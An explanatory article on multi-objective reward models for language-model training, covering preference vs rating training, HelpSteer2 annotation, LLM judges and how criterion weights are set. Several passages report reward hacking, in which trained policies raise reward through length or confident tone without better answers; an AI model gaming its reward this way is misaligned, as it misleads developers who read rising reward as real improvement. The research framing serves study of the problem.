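# Multi-objective reward models: scoring responses on named criteria and combining the scores into one reward

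## What a reward model is, and why its score is split into criteria

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a changed output, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number rating how good the response is. Companies use these numbers late in a chatbot's training, to make a language model that already writes fluently give the answers people want. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so the reward model learns from examples of human or machine judgement. It can then score millions of responses that no person will read. A multi-objective reward model first scores the response on several named criteria, such as correctness, coherence and safety, and then combines these scores into a single number, the aggregate.

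*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how engineers turn a pretrained language model into a reward model. They remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach one that converts the network's final internal state into a single number. The model computes this number in one pass over the prompt and response. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

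*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways developers use such scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses to one prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also filter training data by scoring a large pool of example answers and discarding the weak ones. The most important use here is reinforcement learning, in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the reward model has learned from people's judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model that ranks responses well may still not train a policy well. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop significantly when the reward model and the policy are built from different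 base models, even if the reward model tops a benchmark.

Many of the systems discussed below train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Because only a response's reward relative to its group matters, a group in which every response earns the same reward provides no training signal.

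### Learning from comparisons and learning from ratings

Most reward models learn from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that response A beats response B, given prompt x, to

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

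Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far higher, and it grows steadily as the rejected response's lead increases.

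The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons can therefore determine the reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. A Bradley–Terry score of −5 means nothing on its own. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that one strong model gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65 on a single benchmark.

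The alternative is regression on absolute ratings. Annotators rate each response by itself, and the reward model learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, people rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For helpfulness, 0 means not helpful at all and 4 means perfectly helpful. The model's predictions mostly stay within this scale, so a developer filtering data can keep only responses that score at least 3. Such a threshold makes no sense with Bradley–Terry scores.

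Preference labels and ratings each lose some information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings can also miss differences between responses. When annotators had to choose between two HelpSteer2 responses with the same helpfulness rating, they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

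For a long time nobody could tell whether regression or Bradley–Terry training worked better, because each public dataset had labels for only one of them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same responses and trained the same 70-billion-parameter model each way. They tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that checks whether the better of two responses gets the higher score. The best regression model reached 93.0 and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch reached 92.7, effectively a tie. That Bradley–Terry model used a variant that gives more weight to pairs with a strong preference; the ordinary version reached 91.5. Starting Bradley–Terry training from the finished regression model gave 93.7, so the two kinds of label seem to carry different information. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trained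 a Bradley–Terry score and a set of criterion scores together on one shared network, and reported gains for both.

So accuracy doesn't determine the choice. Ratings have a practical advantage for named criteria because annotators can rate each criterion separately.

### What one number hides

An ordinary reward model gives no reasons with its score. The best-documented problem this has caused is a bias toward longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three sets of questions and conversations using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the reward rose. They then grouped responses of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward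 gain remained. On a set of conversations 27% remained, and on technical questions from Stack Exchange 53% did, so something besides length also contributed to the gain on those two sets.

In their second experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded the learned reward model and rewarded responses only for coming close to a target length. Language models judged the resulting policy better than the untrained one in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. They acknowledge that the judges may themselves favour longer answers. A longer answer can also be more informative. Still, a developer could not have told from the rising reward whether the answers were getting better or only longer.

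These are old models, and developers have since tried to reduce the bias towards length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the short ones 171. A reward model that ignores length should place both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often, but none of the five did. The oldest design still favoured padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, scored long answers lower, sometimes enough to put a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. When a model gives only a single score, it takes an experiment like this to find out whether it favours long answers or short ones.

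Exploiting such a flaw is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward should measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes much of it to a reward that is "too compressed" because it reduces complex aims to a single scalar.

### What splitting the score was for

Researchers split the score into criteria primarily in the hope of seeing what produced it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe a hypothetical reward model that shows 40% of a response's high score coming from helpfulness and 60% from length. Anyone could then see the bias toward length and correct it by resetting the model so that helpfulness counts for 100%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also lists interpretability and control first among the reasons for splitting rewards into criteria.

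Identifying a flaw in a reward model is easier than fixing it. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score and trained a small policy with GRPO, the responses got shorter. They also became more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, though multiple-choice accuracy held. Neither shift occurred without the penalty. Features such as length and confidence are correlated, so when training can no longer raise the reward through one, it does so through another. The reward in this experiment was still one opaque score with a length term attached, so the experiment did not test a fully split reward. Still, the results make it hard to believe that one feature can be adjusted without affecting the others.

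*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting the score also helps a model learn, because it allows partial credit. If a check gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else, every response to a hard question may earn 0 early in training. GRPO then has no signal to learn from, because it relies on differences in reward within the group. Scoring the same responses on five yes-or-no criteria with suitably different weights allows up to 32 possible rewards, so a response that gets the terminology right and the conclusion wrong earns more than one that gets nothing right.

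Bhattarai and colleagues add that if a judge (a language model that a developer prompts to score responses) makes independent errors of the same size on every criterion, the errors partly cancel in the total. With ten equally weighted criteria, the variance of the error falls to a tenth of what it would be with one. Unequal weights weaken the effect. If one criterion carries half the weight and five others carry a tenth each, the errors cancel only as much as they would with 3.3 equally weighted criteria. The assumption of independence is also optimistic. In their own system, a single call to the judge returns all the criterion scores for a response, so a judge that misreads the response could easily get several criteria wrong at once, and they concede that correlated errors do not average away.

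The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on questions not used in training, and it also improved on four outside reasoning benchmarks. But it was compared only with the base model and a supervised starting point, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from splitting the score and how much would have come from training on the same material with one overall grade.

Splitting the score into criteria does not guarantee higher accuracy. In NVIDIA's matched comparison, the regression model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 of the model trained on helpfulness alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues add that users of the single-attribute model do not have to combine five scores that might conflict.

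### The formula, and who chooses the weights

Combining them usually means a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · sᵢ(x, y)

For prompt x and response y, the aggregate R is the sum of the scores sᵢ on each criterion i, each multiplied by that criterion's weight wᵢ. R is the one number that ranking, filtering and training use.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for correctness, 0.1 for coherence and 0.3 for safety. Response A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0 on the three criteria, and response B scores 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, so their aggregate scores are 0.89 and 0.76. The gap of 0.13 can be divided exactly among the criteria. A gains 0.18 on correctness and loses 0.05 on coherence, and safety makes no difference. Bhattarai and colleagues rely on this property when they say that an element missing from an answer lowers the score by exactly its weighted share. The training algorithm, GRPO, receives only the aggregates,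 so the policy gets no separate signal that A's higher reward came from correctness.

Writing the weights as wᵢ(x) lets them change with the prompt. This is useful because, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues explain, safety should count heavily on a prompt that could easily draw out a harmful response but hardly matters on a mathematics problem. Systems differ in who or what sets the weights, and the table gives three examples. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an NVIDIA model, rates responses on HelpSteer2's five attributes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a written list of weighted criteria, or rubric, for each prompt. ArmoRM, the model of Wang, Xiong and colleagues, sets the weights with a small extra network called the gating network.

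| Who or what fixes w | Does w change with the prompt? | How the weights arise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, with one vector for all prompts | No | The developer chooses or fits them once | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward |
| The author of a rubric, a person or a language model | Yes, and so do the criteria | The author writes them beside the criteria, before any scoring | Rubrics as Rewards |
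| A gating network | Yes, over a fixed list of criteria | The network computes them from the prompt each time | ArmoRM |

Rubrics differ from fixed weights, even though both express weights as plain numbers or labels, because each rubric applies to only one prompt. A medical question and a physics question get unrelated criteria as well as different weights. For this reason, Gunjal and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the total of the weights, so that a prompt with a long rubric does not produce a larger reward than a prompt with a short one.

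A rubric's weights are set before scoring starts, unlike those a gating network assigns. A doctor can read the rubric for a medical question, decide that a warning about drug interactions should be more than "optional", and change the label before the policy trains on any responses. A developer can also see the weights a gating network assigns, but only by running the network on the prompt, and changing them in a principled way requires retraining it.

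The table leaves out some hybrids. Shan and Shao also list methods that derive rubric weights from the correlations between criteria or from the confidence of the evaluation. The formula does not apply under implicit aggregation, where a judge reads the entire rubric and returns one overall score. The rubric may still label criteria as essential or optional, but no one can check what weight the judge gave them.

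## How a response gets a score on each criterion

The criterion scores in the weighted sum come from attribute heads or from judges. An attribute head is a trained output layer that predicts how people would rate a response on each of a fixed list of criteria. A judge takes a written criterion and rates how well the response meets it. Heads take little compute to run, but they can score only criteria that already have thousands of collected ratings, while a judge can score a newly written criterion.

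### Attribute heads

An ordinary reward model turns the network's internal state after the last token into a single number. An attribute head turns the same state, a long list of numbers f(x, y) for prompt x and response y, into one score per criterion:

sᵢ(x, y) = vᵢ · f(x, y)

Here vᵢ is a list of trained coefficients for criterion i, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If tᵢ is the rating the response received, training minimises the squared error Σᵢ (sᵢ − tᵢ)² over all rated responses. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues put a five-output head on models of 70 and 340 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the network and trained only the coefficients, so each criterion became a separate linear regression. If the network is trained too, the ratings on one criterion also change the features that all the other scores depend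 on.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for synonyms of "beautiful" and got a list that mixed good answers such as "gorgeous" with adverbs such as "nicely". Annotators rated the response 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. The model predicted 2.78, 2.86, 3.48, 1.38 and 1.30. All five predictions are 0.14 to 0.70 points too low, but the model, like the annotators, scored coherence highest and complexity and verbosity lowest.

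### What the annotators rated

The definitions of these five criteria and the 0-to-4 scale come from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2.

| Criterion | What the annotator rates | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | Misses what the user wanted | Fully in line with what the user wanted |
| Correctness | Factual accuracy, and coverage of everything the prompt requires | Wrong, irrelevant, or no attempt at the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
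| Coherence | Clarity, consistency and absence of repetition | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | How sophisticated the language is | A child could follow it | It takes an expert to write it |
| Verbosity | Length and detail, relative to what the prompt calls for | As short as it can be | Very long, wordy or detailed |

Only the first three scales run from bad to good. A 4 for verbosity describes the response, and whether that is welcome depends on the user. Verbosity ratings also depend on how much detail the prompt called for, so the guidelines allow two responses of equal length to get different ratings. Correctness includes completeness, so a response with no false statements still loses points for leaving something out.

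In one example from the guidelines, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. A response that only copied the passage's first sentence got 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, but 4 for coherence because the copied sentence is clear. A proper summary got 4 on all three. An accurate coherence head should therefore give high scores to some useless responses.

### How far the annotators agreed

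For HelpSteer, one annotator rated each response. After early trials, Wang and colleagues judged this too noisy, so for HelpSteer2 they had at least three people rate each response. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response. Annotators also rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep their ratings consistent.

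They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, a disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between scores of 0 and 1.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
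|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ at first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| κ after improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| κ in the final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The rise in agreement comes partly from better annotation and partly from selection. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, for instance on whether to consider earlier turns when rating coherence. They also kept only the three ratings in closest agreement, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and finally dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. The final dataset excludes about half of all the annotations. The last filter used only helpfulness ratings, which explains why it raised κ by 0.085 for helpfulness and by only 0.011 for complexity.

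The figure for coherence can be low even if annotators usually gave similar scores. Most HelpSteer2 responses score near the top of the coherence scale, so two annotators would rarely differ much even by chance. This makes the denominator in the formula small, so minor disagreements lower κ a lot.

Either way, the coherence head has less to learn from. If annotators err at random, their errors average out over many examples. But the number of examples needed grows with the variance of the errors, and HelpSteer2 has only 21,362 rated responses. When responses also differ little in coherence, the same amount of error hides more of the real differences. If annotators interpret the criterion differently, more data doesn't help, because the head learns an average of their interpretations. The coherence score looks as precise as the helpfulness score, so a developer can't tell from the output that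 it is less reliable.

### Merging datasets that rate different things

No single dataset covers every criterion a developer might want. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues trained one model on their own five criteria and on quality, humour, toxicity and creativity from the volunteer-labelled Open Assistant dataset. For ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues merged datasets with 19 criteria in total, and had to solve three problems to do so.

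HelpSteer ratings run from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback ratings run from 1 to 10, and BeaverTails marks responses only as safe or unsafe. Wang, Xiong and colleagues mapped all of these linearly into the range from 0 to 1. In their published code, a HelpSteer rating of 3 becomes 0.7. The rescaling stops the dataset with the widest scale from dominating the squared error, but it doesn't make the numbers equivalent, because one group of raters may give a 0.7 more readily than another.

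HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include ratings for helpfulness, and HelpSteer's correctness criterion is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues gave each criterion in each dataset its own output because about 200 people in the United States had rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback, using different guidelines. The model therefore produces two helpfulness scores, which can differ.

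Finally, most labels were missing, since a HelpSteer response has no UltraFeedback ratings. The solution is to leave those terms out of the loss:

loss = Σᵢ mᵢ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

where mᵢ is 1 if the response has a rating on criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Filling the gaps with zeros or averages would have taught the heads false ratings. The drawback is that each head learns only from the prompts in its own dataset and yet gives a score to every response. A head whose ratings all came from programming answers still returns a number for a poem, and no training example has ever checked that number.

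### Training a preference head and attribute heads together

Even after merging, ratings are scarce compared with preference pairs. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains one model, SMORM, on both. Its shared network has a preference head that learns from the pairs and an attribute head that learns from the ratings. Training minimises the sum of their losses, and the pairs and ratings need not share any prompts.

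The preference head should benefit from the ratings because training on them makes the network represent distinctions that a better-or-worse label doesn't record, such as the one between a long answer and a correct one. The many pairs should help the attribute head by training the network to separate good responses from bad ones, since 20,000 ratings may be too few to do this.

Two theorems support this reasoning. Under the first, if ratings and preferences point in the same direction on average, the average attribute score is at least c times the preference score minus a constant ε. This is a weak guarantee because it covers only the average over the criteria, so one criterion can still score very low. The proof also assumes that the features have a bounded size, in which case the inequality always holds for a large enough ε, so the result is informative only when ε is small. Under the second,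 more useful theorem, if the same underlying features suit both tasks, joint training estimates them more precisely, and the expected squared error of both heads falls as the data grows.

The experiments used two combinations of data: 400,000 preference pairs with 240,000 rated responses from UltraFeedback, and 40,000 pairs with 20,000 from HelpSteer2. The baseline for the attribute head was a model trained on the ratings alone. With a 7-billion-parameter network and the smaller combination, the better response had the higher average attribute score in 79.9% of RewardBench tasks, compared with 66.0% for the baseline. On RM-Bench, a similar benchmark, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 64.4%. Across both combinations and two network sizes, the gains ranged from 4.4 to 13.9 points on RewardBench and from 2.3 to 12.4 on RM-Bench. The preference head gained less. On a 2-billion-parameter network, its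 RewardBench score rose from 68.2 to 72.8 with the larger combination and from 64.2 to 71.0 with the smaller.

An 8-billion-parameter version with a gating network scored 90.4 on RewardBench, the same as ArmoRM in that comparison, with fewer rated samples than the 585,400 used to train ArmoRM's criterion scoring. The two models started from different base models and were trained on different preference pairs, so joint training does not explain the whole reduction in ratings.

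These benchmarks test only which response is better overall. The attribute scores could have improved on them because each head became a better measure of its own criterion, or because all five moved closer to general preference, which would make the separate scores less useful. The reported results don't show which happened.

### What a judge's answer can look like

Judges avoid the need for ratings on every criterion, but someone still has to choose the form of their answers. The simplest is yes or no. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes/no labels on the grounds that human annotators can reproduce them, whereas a graded scale needs careful design and more subjective calibration. However, yes/no labels don't record how well a response meets a criterion. If the criterion is "explains the method clearly", an explanation with one muddled paragraph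 must either pass fully or fail completely.

A rating from 1 to 10 records how fully a response meets a criterion, but the judge and the reader have to agree on what a 6 means. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLBFF* that this is hard for overall quality and harder for narrow criteria, because nobody can say where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins. They therefore trained a reward model on yes/no labels, which another language model had extracted from people's written comments. The extracting model could also answer "partially", and did so for 13.8% of the criteria it extracted. Wang and colleagues discarded these because the comments didn't show whether a response met a criterion 25% or 75% of the way. Their training data therefore lacks the cases in which a scale would have been most useful.

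Their reward model gets some gradation back in another way. It reads the prompt, the response and the criterion, and assigns probabilities to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. The score is

s = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.41. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 2.20, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 4.60. Two responses that both pass can therefore receive different rewards, and GRPO can learn from the difference. The model generates only one word to produce the score, which takes less than 0.1 seconds, while a version that reasons before answering takes more than 10 seconds.

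However, this number measures the model's confidence, not how fully the response meets the criterion. A score near 0 can mean that the response half meets the criterion or that the model is uncertain. The score also has no upper limit, so a criterion scored with high confidence can outweigh several others in a weighted sum unless the developer rescales the score.

### How accurate judges are on single criteria

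To test their models, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 response pairs in which all three annotators agreed that one response meets a given criterion and the other doesn't. The fast model scored the response that meets the criterion higher in 91.6% of pairs. Its accuracy ranged from 87.5% for answering in the right language to 100% for avoiding repetition. The version that reasons first reached only 83.8% overall and 79.7% on relevance, although it beat the fast model on two benchmarks that mostly test correctness. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models learn to give correctness too much weight.

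However, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that had never seen the criteria scored 89.5%. In most of these pairs, the response that meets the criterion must also be the better one overall, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a model can judge one criterion separately from the rest. The task looks much harder in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), where annotators wrote their own criteria for pairs of texts, images, videos and other outputs and could also declare a tie. The best commercial model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, agreed with the annotators 66.5% of the time.

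*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' yes/no verdicts on whether responses followed instructions. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the response meets and on those it doesn't, so a judge that always answers "yes" gets 50%. On the hard part of the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 84.8%, but it had helped to set the labels. These figures understate how well judges do on ordinary cases, because Pan and colleagues first discarded every criterion on which four judges agreed. In a separate check against human labels, such unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time.

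Accuracy also depended on the type of criterion. GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time when judging whether items came in the required order, while the open model gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time. All four judges in this comparison had trouble judging whether a response stayed in its assigned role, with accuracy ranging from 71.1% to 81.6%. A short program can often check ordering and format, and Pan and colleagues suggest rule-based checks for format.

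A judge's accuracy also depends on how the developer prompts it. When GPT-4.1 judged one criterion at a time and explained itself first, its balanced accuracy was 82.2%. When it judged the whole checklist in one pass, also with explanations, its balanced accuracy was 70.4%. Without explanations, the figures were 75.5% for separate judgments and 63.4% for the whole checklist. Judging separately takes one call per criterion, which gives developers a reason to use the whole checklist despite its lower accuracy. The prompting method also affects how much judges differ. Given the same responses and a whole checklist without explanations, GPT-4o marked 80% of the criteria as met and GPT-5.1 marked 55%. With separate calls and explanations, three judges marked between 62% and 74% as met.

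In the most recent comparison, graded ratings matched human labels less often than yes/no verdicts did. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive current judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on criteria from seven datasets. On yes/no criteria for chemistry answers and medical advice, the judges matched the human label 70% to 80% of the time. On 90 HelpSteer2 responses rated on five levels, they matched the exact human rating only 39% to 55% of the time. Always guessing the same level for a given criterion would have been right 60% of the time.

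That comparison is too harsh on the judges. A judge that rates everything one level too low does no harm under GRPO, because the differences within a group stay the same. A constant guess is useless for training because it never separates two responses. Quadratic-weighted kappa is a fairer measure, since a constant guess scores 0 on it. The three judges averaged 0.29 to 0.34 against the HelpSteer2 labels. Agreement between the annotators on the same four criteria (all but helpfulness) averaged 0.55, though only after the filtering described above. So the judges do detect real differences between responses, but they agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

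A likely reason is that the annotators followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Rao and Callison-Burch, who wrote their own short versions of the criteria, offer this explanation only tentatively. On essays by English learners, people put 36.3% of the ratings in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. A judge that almost never uses the top of the scale cannot reward an excellent response more than a good one. Only Perplexity's Decider beat the constant guess on HelpSteer2, with 63.1%, and its training data included HelpSteer2's labels. It had learned the annotators' conventions from examples, much as an attribute head does, though it may also have seen some of the test items.

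Judges are not fully consistent with themselves either. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran Luna twice on 82 graded items, it gave the same rating on 71. Repeating the call can average out these errors, but not errors that judges share. On the HelpSteer2 responses, kappa between pairs of judges averaged 0.66, about twice their agreement with the human labels. Agreement between two judges is therefore poor evidence that a criterion score is right. Taking the median of several judges' scores never did significantly better than using the most accurate judge alone.

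## Adding up trained attributes with one fixed set of weights

In June 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which had the highest RewardBench score at the time. Its attribute head scores a response on HelpSteer2's five criteria. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that NVIDIA chose this design because its engineers had found that regression on several criteria separated real helpfulness from length better than training on preference pairs did, and picked up finer differences between similar responses.

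In the model card, NVIDIA recommends that users who want a single reward compute a weighted sum, with the same weights for every prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues published these weights together with a second set for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340B | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
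| 70B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |

The table compares two invented answers to the same question. Response A is short and accurate. Response B is longer and more technical and contains a mistake, but it scores slightly higher on helpfulness because it covers more of what the user wanted. The last column shows the difference in scores (A minus B) multiplied by each attribute's weight in the 340B set.

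| Criterion | Weight | A | B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.060 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.370 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 3.8 | 3.6 | +0.092 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.235 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 1.5 | 2.5 | +0.330 |
| Aggregate | | 5.448 | 4.951 | +0.497 |

A scores about half a point higher than B. Correctness contributes most to the lead, but B's extra length lowers its score almost as much as its mistake does. A developer who looked only at helpfulness would have chosen B. With the 70B weights, A's lead is nearly the same, at 0.485.

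The aggregate is not on the annotators' scale. If every criterion score lies between 0 and 4, the aggregate can range from −1.32 to 7.88, so a 4 no longer means "perfectly helpful". The weights also favour sophisticated language and penalise length on every prompt. A child who asks why the sky is blue needs simple language, but the fixed weight of 0.47 on complexity still favours a more complex answer. ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights are designed to avoid this problem.

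### Searching for the weights

Wang, Dong and colleagues searched in steps of 0.01 for the weights that gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. This search takes little compute because the reward model scores each response once and only the weighted sum has to be recalculated. They then reported the model's accuracy with those weights on the same benchmark. The reported 92.0 is therefore somewhat inflated, since the weights may partly fit peculiarities of those 2,985 tasks.

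The effect can't be large, because the 340B model scored only 1.0 point lower with the helpfulness score alone, which needs no search. That result, 91.0, would still have put it ahead of ArmoRM, the next-best model in the comparison, which scored 90.8.

The exact values of the weights hardly matter either. Searching in steps of 0.1 lowered the result by 0.1 points, and searching only whole numbers lowered it by 0.2. This is probably because the helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other rarely changes which response wins. The correctness weight is two and a half times the helpfulness weight in the 340B set but only 1.2 times in the 70B set, so the 340B ratio shouldn't be read as the relative importance of the two attributes.

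In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 from 40 base models. They searched for each one's weights, in steps of 0.05, on the validation part of HelpSteer2-Preference, then measured accuracy on RewardBench. Keeping the search separate from the test removes the bias, but the validation part has only 352 pairs. A single pair changes accuracy by 0.28 points, so many sets of weights must score the same or nearly the same. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best one of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%, a far larger effect than the weights had in NVIDIA's test.

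When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained policies with the 70B reward model, they used the shorter formula 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose it because it best separated better responses from worse ones on RewardBench prompts. It omits the five-part formula's reward for complexity and penalty for verbosity. For the invented pair above, it would shrink A's lead from 0.485 to 0.36.

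### Fitting the weights to preference pairs

Instead of trying out combinations, a developer can calculate weights from preference pairs. Putting the weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(A beats B | x) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ), with dᵢ = sᵢ(x, A) − sᵢ(x, B).

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers. The inputs are the differences in criterion scores, and the coefficients are the weights. The formula has no constant term, because being labeled "A" should not give a response an advantage.

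If A stands for the preferred response in every pair, fitting minimises the sum of −log σ(Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ) over the pairs. One step of gradient descent on one pair changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η · (1 − σ(Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ)) · dᵢ

where η is a small step size. The weight rises if the preferred response scored higher on that criterion and falls if it scored lower. The middle factor is close to zero for pairs that the current weights already predict with confidence, so those pairs change little.

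Suppose annotators prefer A in the invented pair. With all weights starting at zero and η = 0.1, the first step adds 0.025 to the correctness weight and subtracts 0.05 from the verbosity weight. It also subtracts 0.01 from the helpfulness weight, because the preferred response happened to score lower on helpfulness. Such accidents can cancel out only over a large number of pairs.

Fitted weights can be read as odds. If two responses differ by one point on criterion i and are equal on the rest, the odds that the higher-scoring one wins are e^wᵢ to 1, so a weight of 0.7 gives odds of about two to one. Weights found by searching for the highest accuracy don't give these odds, because multiplying them all by ten would change the odds but leave every ranking, and so the accuracy, the same.

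### What a negative weight means

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) fitted weights in this way for a model that writes peer reviews of scientific papers. They scored reviews on nine criteria. Eight measure how much of a review consists of sentences of a given kind, such as criticism, praise, examples or suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. The preference data were people's votes on which of two reviews was better.

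Ordinary logistic regression gave five of the nine criteria negative weights, including −0.74 for examples and −0.20 for criticism. A policy trained on these weights would get a higher reward by removing examples from its reviews. Taechoyotin and Acuna did not consider the negative weights sensible, and repeated the fit with a model that allowed for ties and required every weight to be zero or more.

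Sometimes a negative weight is reasonable because people want less of something, and verbosity is an obvious candidate.

A negative weight can also correct an error in another score. Suppose people care only about correctness, but the correctness score is 0.3 points too high for every point of verbosity. The best formula is then correctness minus 0.3 × verbosity, even though nobody objects to length. NVIDIA's weight of −0.33 therefore means only that the aggregate ranks the less verbose response higher when the other four scores are equal. It isn't evidence that annotators disliked long responses, and in the HelpSteer2 ratings, verbosity has a slightly positive correlation with helpfulness (0.06).

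The −0.05 weight for discussing results may also be noise. Taechoyotin and Acuna estimated nine weights from only 130 samples, so a value that small could easily have come out positive. Even their best fitted model scored only 0.57 on held-out votes by F1, a measure of predictive accuracy between 0 and 1.

Requiring positive weights still gave the policy little reward for criticism. After rescaling so that the weights added up to nine, METEOR had a weight of 8.67, suggestions 0.16 and importance 0.11. The other six criteria, including criticism, had 0.01 each, and only because Taechoyotin and Acuna added a small amount to keep every criterion in the reward. METEOR's weight overstates its influence because its scores are much smaller than those for the other criteria, but METEOR still supplied about four fifths of the average reward for human-written reviews.

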